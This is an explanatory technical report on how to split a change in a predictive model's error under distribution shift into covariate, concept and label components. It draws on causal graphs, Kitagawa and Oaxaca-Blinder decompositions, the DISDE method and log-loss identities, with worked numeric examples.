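# Attributing a change in model error to its sources in distribution shift

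## What a performance gap is and what it means to attribute it

A predictive model estimates an outcome from recorded data about a case. Hospitals use such models to estimate the risk of sepsis or death, and lenders use them to estimate the chance of default. Developers measure a model's average error on data from one place and period, but other people then use the model elsewhere and in later years, where its average error is often different. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) cites a sepsis model used in hundreds of American hospitals. One evaluation found that it performed substantially worse in use than its vendor had claimed.

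Statisticians call a difference between two such datasets a distribution shift, and real shifts usually have several parts. The new hospital may treat older patients, follow other protocols and use another laboratory, and its database may handle missing values differently. Attributing the change in error means dividing it into amounts, one for each part of the shift, that add up to the total change.

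### The gap

Write f for the model. It stays fixed: nobody retrains or adjusts it between the two measurements, so apart from sampling noise any difference in its error comes from the data. A loss function scores each prediction against what happened. For a predicted probability of death f(x) and an outcome y, coded 1 for death and 0 for survival, a common choice is the squared error (y − f(x))², whose average is the Brier score. The source is the environment in which the developer built or validated the model, and the target is the environment whose error needs explaining. The performance gap is

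gap = E_target[loss] − E_source[loss]

where E stands for the average over all cases in that environment. A positive gap means that the model does worse in the target. Not everyone subtracts in this order: *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) takes the training figure minus the deployment figure, so a reader has to check the sign before comparing papers.

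In *Why did the Model Fail?*, for example, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained a model on records from four hospitals in the Midwestern United States to predict death in intensive care, then tested it on patients from four hospitals in the South. Its Brier score rose by 0.0366. Part of that gap is artificial. Earlier work had found little loss of performance between regions in these data, so the researchers removed some of the older patients from the Midwestern sample to add a known kind of shift.

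The source loss has to come from held-out data, as in the experiments of Cai and colleagues, or overfitting will be mistaken for distribution shift. It also has to be an average of losses computed for individual patients. The popular AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, is computed over pairs of patients, so it does not fit the definition directly.

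### Covariate, concept and label shift

Let X be the inputs and Y the outcome. Each environment has a joint distribution P(X, Y), which one can always write as a product:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X) describes who the patients are, and P(Y | X) describes how often patients with a given record die. A change in P(X) is a covariate shift, and a change in P(Y | X) is a concept shift, sometimes called an "outcome shift" or "Y|X-shift". Many papers use "covariate shift" only when P(Y | X) stays the same. This report uses it for any change in P(X), because real shifts mix the two kinds and we need a name for each part to attribute the error.

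The same joint distribution also factors the other way round:

P(X, Y) = P(Y) · P(X | Y)

Here P(Y) is the overall frequency of the outcome, and P(X | Y) describes what patients with and without it look like. A change in P(Y) is called label shift, again usually with the assumption that P(X | Y) stays the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) lists half a dozen other names for it, including prior probability shift, target shift and class-prior change.

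Because both products describe the same data, one change can be classified as different kinds of shift. Suppose 10% of patients have an infection in the source and 30% in the target, and a test comes back positive for 80% of infected and 10% of uninfected patients in both. In terms of P(Y) and P(X | Y), only the prevalence has changed, which is a label shift. In terms of P(X) and P(Y | X), both distributions have changed. Positive results rise from 17% of all tests to 31%, and the share of positive results that are correct rises from 47% to 77%. Someone who uses only the first product will report both a covariate shift and a concept shift.

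The same change can be both label shift and covariate shift. González and colleagues describe a case in which the two classes have no inputs in common, so X determines Y. A change in class prevalence then alters P(X) but leaves P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) unchanged, so it meets both definitions.

Which description to use depends on whether X causes Y or Y causes X. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argue that the process by which a cause produces its effect carries no information about how common the cause is, so either can change without the other. If X causes Y, then P(Y | X) should stay the same when P(X) changes. If Y causes X, as when a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image of a 7, then P(X | Y) should stay the same when P(Y) changes, while P(Y | X) changes with P(Y). This independence is an assumption. It is plausible for many physical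 processes but less safe for hospitals, where a change in the mix of patients can change how staff treat them.

van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, carries the argument into medicine. Prognosis mostly runs from cause to effect (age and cholesterol to a later heart attack), while diagnosis mostly runs from effect to cause (chest pain to a heart attack in progress). When only the mix of patients differs between a general practice and a hospital, a perfectly calibrated prognostic model, one whose 10% risks come true 10% of the time, should stay calibrated, but its ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients will usually change. A diagnostic model should show the opposite pattern.

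Van Amsterdam partly tested the theory using a published review of cardiovascular models. The variance of the relative change in AUC between the original study and later validations was about 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% interval 3.4 to 15.1). This agrees with the theory, but only 16 of the 1,170 usable validations were of diagnostic models. The review had no figures on calibration, so that half of the claim went untested.

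### Causal graphs, mechanisms and hybrid distributions

With more than two variables the number of possible factorisations grows quickly, and a causal graph picks out one. The graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, with no loops. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, use it to write the joint distribution as a product with one factor per variable:

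P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) · … · P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The parents of a variable are its direct causes. Each factor is a causal mechanism, and for a variable without parents the mechanism is its own distribution. In the intensive-care case, age has no parents, vital signs depend on age and other demographic variables, and death depends on several variables.

Working with mechanisms leaves fewer possible sources of the gap to consider. If only the age distribution differs between the Midwest and the South, the distributions of blood pressure, laboratory values and deaths will differ too, because age influences them. A method that compares variables one at a time would flag all of these variables, even though only the mechanism for age has changed.

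The price is that someone has to supply the graph. Zhang and colleagues show with a small example why the gap cannot replace it. The model is f(x) = φx, with squared error as the loss. Suppose that X causes Y: X has mean μ and variance 1, and Y equals X plus independent noise of variance 1. The error is then (1 − φ)X plus the noise, and its average square is (1 − φ)²(μ² + 1) + 1. If the mean of X moves from μ₁ to μ₂, the gap is

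(1 − φ)² (μ₂² − μ₁²)

If the arrow is reversed, so that Y has the shifting mean and X equals Y plus noise, the gap stays the same. With φ = 0.5 and a mean that moves from 0 to 2, it is 1 in both cases. But all of it belongs to the mechanism of the causal variable, which is X when X causes Y and Y when the arrow is reversed. We can't in general determine the direction of the arrow from observational data either, so the attribution depends on outside knowledge.

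Given a graph, a hybrid distribution is a joint distribution that takes some of its factors from the target and the rest from the source. The loss on a hybrid is what the loss would be if only the mechanisms taken from the target had changed. In medical imaging, for instance, one hybrid combines the new hospital's annotation protocol with the old hospital's scanner settings.

In a toy version of the intensive-care case, the only input is whether a patient is over 75. The model predicts a 5% risk of death for younger patients and 20% for older ones, and both figures are exactly right in the source. A correct forecast of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for younger patients and 0.16 for older ones. In the target, older patients make up a larger share of the total. Their death rate is also higher, at 30%, which raises their expected squared error to 0.3 × 0.8² + 0.7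 × 0.2² = 0.22. The death rate and expected squared error for younger patients stay the same.

| Patients over 75 | Death rate over 75 | Distribution | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | source | 0.08125 |
| 50% | 20% | hybrid: target ages, source mortality | 0.10375 |
| 30% | 30% | hybrid: source ages, target mortality | 0.09925 |
| 50% | 30% | target | 0.13375 |

The gap is 0.0525. Changing the ages first attributes 0.0225 of it to the ages and the remaining 0.03 to mortality. Changing mortality first attributes only 0.018 to mortality and 0.0345 to the ages. The order matters because the two changes compound: the target has more of the patients whose risk the model now understates. Any attribution needs a rule for this overlap, and a common one is the Shapley value, which averages a mechanism's contribution over all possible orders. The two middle rows also pose a practical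 problem, because no hospital has such patients and an analyst can only imitate them by reweighting real ones.

### Why contributions carry signs

The size of a shift is a poor guide to its effect on the loss. In the linear example above, a model with φ = 1 has a gap of zero however far the mean of X moves, because it matches the true relation everywhere. Similarly, *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, which studies chest radiographs, notes that an image classifier's internal representation of an image can move along directions that the final classification step ignores. Conversely, a change in the distribution of a variable that the model never sees can raise its loss if that variable influences the outcome.

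Some shifts reduce the loss. If only 10% of the target's patients are over 75, and mortality in each age group is the same as in the source, the toy model's average loss falls from 0.08125 to 0.05875 because young patients are easier to predict. A concept shift can also reduce the loss. If the death rate of the older patients fell from 20% to 10%, their expected squared error would fall from 0.16 to 0.10, even though the model would now predict twice their true risk.

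Effects of opposite sign can offset each other. If the target population is younger and also has the higher death rate of 30%, the total loss is 0.06475, a gap of −0.0165. When the ages are changed first, they contribute −0.0225 and mortality contributes +0.006. A clinician who saw only the total would think the model had improved, even though it understates the risk of every older patient.

A measure of how far apart two distributions are cannot attribute a performance gap, because it does not show whether the loss rose or fell. Budhathoki and colleagues divide up a change in the data using the KL divergence, the expected log ratio of two distributions, which is never negative. In the linear example, the divergence is 2 whether the mean of X moves from 0 to 2 or from 2 back to 0, but the loss at φ = 0.5 rises by 1 in the first case and falls by 1 in the second.

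### Detection, prediction and attribution

Detecting a distribution shift, describing it, and attributing a change in model error to it are separate tasks that are easy to confuse. Detection asks whether the data have changed, usually with a statistical test on the inputs. It is fast because it needs no outcomes, but *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that such a test gives no signal when P(Y | X) changes and P(X) does not, and that some of the drift it does find is harmless. The data can also shift while performance stays steady. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* concludes from experiments on medical images, including X-rays from the arrival of COVID-19, that performance alone is not a good proxy for drift. *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (Kulinski and Inouye, 2023) describes how the data moved, using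 maps that carry source cases onto target cases, but this description does not include the model's loss.

Prediction means estimating how well the model is doing in the target before the outcomes are known. A bank learns of a default months after it grants the loan, and a subscription service must wait to see who leaves. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show how much such an estimate depends on assumptions about the shift. They took a model that predicts which users will leave a music service and lowered the users' recorded activity in two ways: either the users really were less active, or a failed database join had replaced half of the activity records with zeros.

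When behaviour had changed, an estimator that assumes a change in the population predicted the model's F1 score (a measure between 0 and 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms) with an average error of 0.01. When the join had failed, its error was 0.16, larger than the 0.09 error from assuming that nothing had happened.

Attribution divides a performance gap among its sources. In the standard setting, the analyst has outcomes from both environments, so the total gap is known up to sampling error and the uncertainty is in how much each source contributes. A detected shift may receive a share of zero, and an accurate prediction of the total gap may not identify its sources.

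### What an attribution is for

Separating a performance gap into parts is useful because the parts call for different repairs. Cai and colleagues illustrate this with models that predict from American census data whether a person has a job. A model trained on West Virginia data was right for 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland. The researchers had left education out of the inputs, and Marylanders have more of it, so people with the same inputs had different chances of having a job in the two states. Most of the gap therefore came from concept shift. Adding education to the West Virginia data and fitting a new model raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%, without needing a large new sample from Maryland.

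Two more experiments concerned age. In the first, a model trained only on people up to 25 scored 66% on the general population, and the decomposition attributed the loss to kinds of people missing from the training data. Reweighting cannot correct for missing people, so the researchers trained on more data from all ages, which raised the score to 73%. In the second, the training data merely contained too many young people, and reweighting the existing sample was enough to raise the score from 69% to 80%.

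These cases are favourable because the researchers had built the shifts and knew what to look for. An analyst who finds a large concept shift in practice still has to guess that education is the missing variable, and may find that no available variable helps and that only new labelled data from the target would.

As the music service example shows, correctly attributing a performance gap to the inputs may not determine how to fix it. If users have become less active, the firm may need to retrain or recalibrate the model, but if a join has failed, it should fix the join. Sometimes the model needs no change. A prognostic model may separate patients less well in a new hospital because more of them have risks near 50%. Van Amsterdam argues that the patients there are harder to tell apart, which by itself is no reason to refit the model.

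## Splitting the gap into changed inputs and a changed input–outcome relation

The simplest attribution splits the change in error into two parts, one due to changed inputs and one due to a changed relation between inputs and outcome. Demographers split differences in death rates the same way in the 1950s.

### Composition and rates

A town with many pensioners has a higher death rate than a university town, even if people of any given age are equally likely to die in both. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a method for separating the two possible reasons for such a difference: the groups that make up each population, and the rates within those groups. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out her formulas. Write w_k for the share of group k in a population and r_k for its rate, with 0 for the source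 and 1 for the target. The difference between the two overall rates is then the sum of

composition = Σ ½(r_k⁰ + r_k¹) · (w_k¹ − w_k⁰)

rates = Σ ½(w_k⁰ + w_k¹) · (r_k¹ − r_k⁰)

where Σ adds over the groups. Each part multiplies a difference in one quantity by the average of the other.

Kitagawa's formulas apply to a classifier's error rate and also to an average loss. In the toy intensive-care example, the share of patients over 75 rises from 30% to 50%, their average squared error rises from 0.16 to 0.22, and that of younger patients stays at 0.0475. The formulas attribute 0.0285 of the 0.0525 gap to composition and 0.024 to rates.

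She also gave a version with three components. The change in composition, at the source's rates, contributes 0.0225, and the change in rates, at the source's composition, contributes 0.018. The remaining 0.012 is an interaction, which is the 20 percentage points of extra older patients multiplied by the extra loss of 0.06 on each. The two-component version splits this interaction equally between composition and rates.

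The method needs only a table of shares and rates, so researchers can use it when confidentiality prevents them from sharing individual records, as Oaxaca and Sierminska point out. Two hospitals comparing a model often face this restriction.

Two economists later published a regression version in the same year, neither of them aware of Kitagawa's work: Alan Blinder, and Ronald Oaxaca, in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets* (1973). Their subject was pay. One fits a linear regression of log wages on characteristics such as education and experience, separately for men and for women. Because a least-squares line passes through the averages, the difference in average log wages is exactly

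Ȳ_m − Ȳ_f = (X̄_m − X̄_f) · β_m + X̄_f · (β_m − β_f)

Here X̄ is a group's average characteristics and β is its regression coefficients, which give the pay associated with each characteristic. Economists call the first product the explained part because it comes from differences in qualifications. They call the second the unexplained part. It can include the effects of any relevant characteristics missing from the regression, so reading it as a measure of discrimination, as some do, is risky. The employment model trained in West Virginia had the same problem when education was missing from its inputs.

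The formula values the difference in qualifications at men's rates of pay, but women's would do as well:

Ȳ_m − Ȳ_f = (X̄_m − X̄_f) · β_f + X̄_m · (β_m − β_f)

Switching from the men's coefficients to the women's generally changes the two parts but not their sum. In his lecture notes *The Econometrics of Wage Decompositions*, Oaxaca (2009) calls this the index number problem. He notes that one can also use coefficients between the men's and the women's, so there are infinitely many choices. Economists have proposed the simple average of the two sets, an average weighted by each sex's share of the workforce, and the coefficients from one regression on everybody. The simple average corresponds to Kitagawa's choice. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that, with the simple average, her method and the regression method give identical numbers, provided that the outcome is binary, the characteristics are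 all categorical and the regression is an ordinary linear one.

Dividing the parts among individual characteristics creates a second ambiguity. In an example from Oaxaca's notes, the salary gap between male and female American professors was 26.6 log points (hundredths of a natural logarithm). Differences in qualifications explained 17.6 of these and left 9.0 unexplained. Professors' highest degree contributed −19.3 log points to the unexplained part when those without an advanced degree were the baseline category, and −1.1 when those with a doctorate were. The choice of baseline is arbitrary, and changing it moves amounts between the degree variable and the regression's constant term without changing the totals of 17.6 and 9.0.

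### The two-term formula

To apply the idea to a predictive model, replace the wage by the loss. Let R_d(x) be the expected loss among cases with inputs x in environment d:

R_d(x) = E_d[loss | X = x]

with d = 0 for the source and d = 1 for the target. R₀ and R₁ differ only if P(Y | X) differs, because the model and the loss function are the same in both places. The average of R_d over the environment's own inputs is its total loss, so the gap is E₁[R₁] − E₀[R₀]. Adding and subtracting E₁[R₀], the loss that the target's cases would have if the source's relation between inputs and outcome still held, gives

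gap = (E₁[R₀] − E₀[R₀]) + E₁[R₁ − R₀]

The bracket compares two sets of inputs under one relation, so it is the contribution of covariate shift. The contribution of concept shift is the other term, which compares two relations on one set of inputs. R₀ and R₁ can have any shape, linear or not.

As with wages, there is a second version. Adding and subtracting E₀[R₁] instead gives

gap = (E₁[R₁] − E₀[R₁]) + E₀[R₁ − R₀]

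Now the source's inputs determine how much weight the change in the relation gets at each x. The two concept-shift terms differ by

E₁[R₁ − R₀] − E₀[R₁ − R₀]

which is Kitagawa's interaction in general form. It is positive when the new relation hurts the model most on inputs that have become more common. It is zero when the inputs have not shifted, or when the new relation adds the same loss everywhere.

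### An example in which the order decides the answer

The interaction can be as large as most of the gap. Let X be normally distributed with variance 1, and let its mean move from 0 in the source to 2 in the target. The outcome is Y = θX plus independent noise, and θ falls from 1 to 0.5. The model is f(x) = x, which is exactly right in the source, and the loss is squared error. The model's error on a case is (θ − 1)X plus the noise, so

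R_d(x) = (1 − θ_d)² x² + noise variance

The noise variance is the same everywhere and cancels from every difference, so leave it out. R₀ is then zero for every x, and R₁(x) is 0.25x². The average of X² is its squared mean plus its variance, which is 1 in the source and 5 in the target. This gives four losses:

| Mean of X | θ | Distribution | Loss beyond noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | source | 0 |
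| 2 | 1 | hybrid: only the inputs shift | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | hybrid: only the relation shifts | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.5 | target | 1.25 |

If the inputs change first, they contribute nothing and the change in the relation contributes all 1.25 of the gap. If the relation changes first, it contributes 0.25 and the inputs contribute 1.0. The interaction is 1.0, or 80% of the gap.

Both results are correct answers to different questions. If the population had changed while θ stayed at 1, the loss would not have risen. Now that θ is 0.5, restoring the old population would lower the loss by 1.0, while restoring θ to 1 and keeping the new population would lower it by 1.25. These two reductions add up to 2.25, but the gap is only 1.25, so no additive attribution can report the full effect of each.

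The split also depends on which environment is called the source. If we swap the two labels, keep the same model, and apply the first formula in reverse, the loss falls by 1.25, with 1.0 attributed to the inputs and 0.25 to the relation. Two analysts using the same data and formula would therefore disagree if they chose different hospitals as the source.

There are two common ways to handle the interaction. *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, a 2012 paper on changes in economic distributions, reports it separately from the effects of changing one factor at a time, and criticises how methods that change factors in sequence treat it. Reporting it separately would give 0 for the inputs, 0.25 for the relation and 1.0 for their interaction. Zhang and colleagues instead use the Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which the factors can be changed and gives the inputs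 0.5 and the relation 0.75. Reporting the interaction keeps more information, but an analyst who has to decide what to repair still has 80% of the gap assigned to neither the inputs nor the relation alone.

### Comparing the relations on shared inputs

Both versions of the formula also need losses that the data may not contain. E₁[R₀] is the average of the source's R₀ over the target's inputs. In the example, about 159 of every 1,000 target cases have x above 3, but only about one in 1,000 source cases does, so any estimate of R₀ for those cases rests on very few observations. If a model's developers had data only on people aged 25 or under, they would have no observations from which to estimate R₀ for 50-year-olds.

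Cai and colleagues designed their decomposition, DISDE (short for "distribution shift decomposition"), around this difficulty. They compare R₀ with R₁ only on inputs that are reasonably common in both environments. Cai and colleagues later published the method in the journal *Operations Research*. Let p(x) be the density of the inputs in the source and q(x) their density in the target. The shared input distribution S has a density proportional to

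p(x) · q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is large where both densities are large and zero where either is zero. The idea comes from causal inference, where researchers comparing treated with untreated patients often restrict attention to the kinds of patient found in both groups. Writing E_S for an average over S, the gap has three terms:

harder but familiar inputs = E_S[R₀] − E₀[R₀]

concept shift on shared inputs = E_S[R₁ − R₀]

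inputs rare or unseen in the source = E₁[R₁] − E_S[R₁]

The three terms add up to the gap because E_S[R₀] and E_S[R₁] each cancel out of the sum. The calculation moves from the source's inputs to the shared inputs under the old relation, switches to the new relation on the shared inputs, and then moves to the target's inputs under the new relation.

The toy intensive-care example has two kinds of patient. For younger patients, p is 0.7 and q is 0.5, which gives 0.35/1.2 = 0.292. For older patients, p is 0.3 and q is 0.5, which gives 0.15/0.8 = 0.1875. Rescaling these values to sum to 1 gives a shared distribution of 60.9% younger and 39.1% older patients. The model's average loss on this distribution is 0.0915 under the source's mortality rates and 0.115 under the target's. The 0.0525 gap therefore divides into 0.010 for harder but familiar inputs, 0.023 for concept shift and 0.019 for inputs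 rare or unseen in the source.

The last term's label can mislead, because the term includes any input that is relatively more common in the target than in the shared distribution, even if that input is not rare in the source. In this example, three in ten of the source's patients are over 75, so no kind of patient is rare there, yet the term is almost twice as large as the one for familiar inputs. Cai and colleagues warn that the split of an input's effect between the two input terms may have no particular meaning, and they suggest treating the two terms as qualitatively similar in practice.

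That term can also include concept shift, because it uses the target's relation throughout. Suppose the source had no patients over 75. The shared distribution would then contain only younger patients, whose mortality has not changed, so the concept-shift term would be zero. The whole gap, now 0.08625, would be attributed to inputs unseen in the source, whether the older patients' death rate had always been 30% or had recently risen from 20%, because no source data could distinguish the two. DISDE does not require estimating R₀ outside the shared inputs, but a zero for concept shift then means only that changes in the relation have not raised the model's error, on average, over the inputs that both environments share.

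### How the choice of shared distribution changes the answer

Many distributions could serve as S, which must cover only inputs present in both environments. Cai and colleagues mention two alternatives. One has a density proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x). The other has a density proportional to p(x) + q(x), but set to zero wherever the smaller of p(x) and q(x) is less than some fraction ε of the larger.

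In all of these cases the concept-shift term is E_S[R₁ − R₀], and only the weights change. The older formulas fit the same pattern if the two environments overlap fully. Setting S equal to the target's inputs reproduces the order in which the inputs change first, and setting it equal to the source's inputs reproduces the reverse. An even mixture of both gives Kitagawa's two-component method and the average over orders. In the normal example R₀ is zero everywhere, so the term for harder but familiar inputs is zero under every choice, and the gap of 1.25 divides between the other two terms:

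| Distribution on which the relations are compared | Concept shift | Inputs rare or unseen in the source |
|---|---|---|
| target inputs | 1.25 | 0 |
| source inputs | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| even mixture of the two | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| pq/(p + q) | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| smaller of p and q | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| p + q, with ε = 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| p + q, with ε = 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.66 |

The two smooth definitions of a shared distribution give nearly the same results because both concentrate on values of x around 1, halfway between the two means. The version with a cut-off is less stable. Lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 includes more extreme values of x, where the new relation raises the model's error most, and this increases the concept-shift term by about two thirds.

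Cai and colleagues found much the same when they repeated their census experiments with each definition. The pq/(p + q) and smaller-of-the-two versions led to similar conclusions. They advise against the cut-off version, whose results depended on ε. Their preferred definition, pq/(p + q), also keeps the weights bounded. Reweighting source cases to resemble the target uses the ratio q/p, which in the normal example is 55 at x = 3 and grows without limit. Reweighting them to resemble S uses q/(p + q), which never exceeds 1, so no single case can dominate the estimate.

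Similar definitions can agree on an answer that is not the only valid one. In this example, the model's only fault is a slope that no longer fits, yet DISDE would attribute about a third of the gap to concept shift. It would attribute the rest to the inputs because the wrong slope causes the largest errors at large values of x, which are rare in the source. Reports of DISDE results should therefore include how much the two environments overlap. When they overlap very little, comparing R₀ with R₁ covers a narrow band of cases and provides little information about the rest.

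### Conditioning on something other than the inputs

The same algebra works with any variable Z in place of X, if R_d(z) is the expected loss among cases with Z = z. For Z, Cai and colleagues suggest a subset of the inputs, a neural network's internal features, or metadata that the model does not use. The concept-shift term then covers every change in the data that remains once Z is fixed. Z can also be the outcome, which turns the input terms into label-shift terms.

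The choice of Z can matter as much as the order. In the infection test example from the previous section, 10% of patients are infected in the source and 30% in the target. If the model predicts infection whenever the test is positive, it is wrong for 20% of infected and 10% of uninfected patients in both environments. Its overall error rate rises from 11% in the source to 13% in the target, and a split by outcome attributes all 2 percentage points to the change in prevalence.

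Splitting by test result gives a quite different attribution. The share of positive results that are wrong falls from 53% in the source to 23% in the target, while the share of negative results that are wrong rises from 2.4% to 8.7%. When the inputs change first, the larger number of positive results adds 7.1 points of error and the changed relation removes 5.1. When the relation changes first, it adds 0.1 points and the inputs add 1.9, so even the sign of the concept-shift term depends on the order. Here the split by outcome is clearly preferable, since the infection causes the test result and only its prevalence has changed. DISDE gives no reason to prefer either split, so the analyst has to choose using this kind of causal knowledge.

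### From terms to repairs

Cai and colleagues match each term to a repair from their census experiments. They reweight the source data for harder but familiar inputs, use additional inputs or new labelled target data for concept shift, and add cases of the missing kind for rare or unseen inputs.

These are sensible starting points, but a repair based on the numbers may not work. In the normal example, the largest DISDE term is for rare inputs, which suggests looking for cases with large x. But the new slope is the same for all x, so labelled target cases with ordinary values would also reveal it. A developer who knew that the relation was linear could collect whichever cases were cheapest.

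The term for familiar inputs can also mislead because it can be positive even when refitting the model would not help. In the toy intensive-care example, it is positive because older patients have a larger expected squared error and are more common in the shared distribution than in the source. Their error is larger because a death rate of 20% leaves more uncertainty than one of 5%. The model's predicted risks were exactly right for both age groups in the source, so refitting it to reweighted source data would return the same predictions. R₀(x) is the sum of the uncertainty in the outcome and any error a better model could remove, and neither the two-term formula nor DISDE separates them.

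## Splitting log loss into irreducible uncertainty and model mismatch

An exact formula from information theory splits log loss, the usual training loss for models that output probabilities, into the uncertainty in the outcome and the error that a better model could remove.

### Entropy, KL divergence and mutual information

Log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. A model that predicts a 90% risk of death has a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.105 if the patient dies and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 if the patient survives. The unit is the nat; logarithms to base 2 give bits instead, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

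Entropy measures the uncertainty in an outcome Y with distribution P:

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) ln P(y)

Entropy is the average log loss of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. An event with probability 0.9 has an entropy of 0.325 nats, and a fair coin has 0.693, the maximum for two outcomes. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X.

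The KL divergence is the extra average loss from forecasting Q when the truth is P:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) ln (P(y) / Q(y))

The mismatch term is never negative, and it is zero only when the forecast distribution matches the true one. Swapping the two distributions can change its value. Forecasting 0.9 for an event whose true probability is 0.7 adds 0.154 nats to the expected log loss, while forecasting 0.7 when the true probability is 0.9 adds 0.116.

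Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The mutual information I(X; Y) stays the same if X and Y swap places, and it is zero only when they are independent. The conditional version, I(Y; Z | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z), measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y when X is already known.

### The identity for log loss

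Let P_e(y | x) be the true probability of outcome y at input x in environment e, and let q(y | x) be the model's probability. The average loss at x is −Σ P_e(y | x) ln q(y | x). Multiplying and dividing by P_e(y | x) inside the logarithm splits this into the entropy of the true distribution and its KL divergence from the model. Averaging over the environment's inputs then gives

loss_e = H_e(Y | X) + E_e[KL(P_e(Y | X) ‖ q(Y | X))]

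The first term is irreducible uncertainty and the second is mismatch. The identity is standard, and *ECG-R1* (2026), which presents a language model for interpreting electrocardiograms, also states it separately for each environment. The identity holds for any kind of shift, as long as the model never gives zero probability to something that can happen.

Write M_e for the mismatch in environment e, with 0 for the source and 1 for the target as before. Subtracting the source's identity from the target's gives

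gap = [H₁(Y | X) − H₀(Y | X)] + [M₁ − M₀]

Retraining on target data with the same features can at best reduce M₁ to zero, but it cannot lower H₁(Y | X), which does not depend on the model.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has one input, which is either a or b. It predicts that the probability of a positive outcome is 0.9 when the input is a and 0.6 when it is b. Both predictions are correct in the source, where 80% of cases have input a. In the target, only 40% of cases have input a, and the true probability for those cases has fallen to 0.7. The table gives the losses in nats, each rounded separately.

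| Share with input a | True rate at a | Distribution | Irreducible uncertainty | Mismatch | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.9 | source | 0.395 | 0 | 0.395 |
| 40% | 0.9 | hybrid: only the inputs shift | 0.534 | 0 | 0.534 |
| 80% | 0.7 | hybrid: only the relation shifts | 0.623 | 0.123 | 0.746 |
| 40% | 0.7 | target | 0.648 | 0.061 | 0.710 |

The gap is 0.315. If the inputs change first, the new mix adds 0.139 because b is harder to predict than a. The new rate at a then adds 0.114 through noisier outcomes and 0.061 through mismatch. The outcomes are noisier because an event with probability 0.7 is less predictable than one with probability 0.9. Retraining on target data would change the prediction at a to 0.7 and lower the loss to 0.648, which recovers about a fifth of the gap but leaves the loss well above the original 0.395.

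The split into 0.253 for uncertainty and 0.061 for mismatch does not depend on the order in which the inputs and the relation change, because each term compares the target directly with the source. Order does matter when an analyst divides these amounts between inputs and relation. If the relation changes first, it adds 0.352 to the loss and the new input mix removes 0.037. The new mix lowers the loss because the change in relation makes the model's loss at a (0.765) larger than its loss at b (0.673).

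Uncertainty and mismatch can also move in opposite directions. Suppose instead that the input mix stays the same and the true rate at a rises from 0.9 to 0.98. Uncertainty falls by 0.182 and mismatch rises by 0.041, so the loss falls from 0.395 to 0.254. Because mismatch has risen, refitting the model would lower the loss further.

### What different repairs can remove

The irreducible uncertainty is irreducible only with the present features. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows how the split changes as a forecaster gets more information. Adding a feature B reduces the uncertainty by I(Y; B | X), the information B gives about the outcome Y beyond what X gives. In the census example, B was education.

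They also split the mismatch itself in two. Let S be the model's predicted probability for a case, and C the true rate among all cases that receive that prediction. Then

log loss = E[KL(C ‖ S)] + I(Y; X | S) + H(Y | X)

The first term is miscalibration, and the second, called grouping loss in *Beyond calibration* (2022), is the information lost when a model gives the same prediction to cases with different risks. Recalibration, which replaces each predicted probability with a corrected one, can remove only miscalibration. In an example from Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, half of the cases have a true rate of 0.9, the other half have a true rate of 0.1, and the model predicts 0.5 for everyone. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its mismatch is 0.368 nats.

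In the worked example, a and b receive different predictions, so all of the mismatch is miscalibration. Replacing every prediction of 0.9 with 0.7 would remove the mismatch without refitting the model.

Removing a feature can also lower the target loss. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, studied coloured images of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label in the training data, but only because of how those data were selected. Models that used only the digit had a lower log loss on test data than models that also used colour. Leaving out colour increased the irreducible uncertainty about the label, but it reduced the mismatch by more.

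### The size of a shift

Federici and his co-authors also use mutual information to measure the shift itself. Pool the two datasets and let E be the environment a case comes from (inside I( ) it never means an average). The chain rule of mutual information gives

I(XY; E) = I(X; E) + I(Y; E | X)

The left side measures how much a case's full record reveals about its environment. The first term on the right is the amount the inputs reveal, which they call covariate shift. The second is the further amount the outcome reveals, which they call concept shift. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (Dong, Gong and colleagues, 2024) extends the rule from two environments to any number.

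In the worked example, with equal numbers of source and target cases, the total is 0.104 nats, of which 0.086 is covariate shift and 0.018 is concept shift. The largest possible total for two equally common environments is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, which occurs when the environment can be determined with certainty from every record.

These amounts, like the KL divergence that Budhathoki and colleagues divide among causal mechanisms, measure the size of a shift rather than its effect on a model. The same shift raises the loss of a second model, which predicts 0.7 at a, by only 0.160 and lowers its mismatch from 0.093 to zero.

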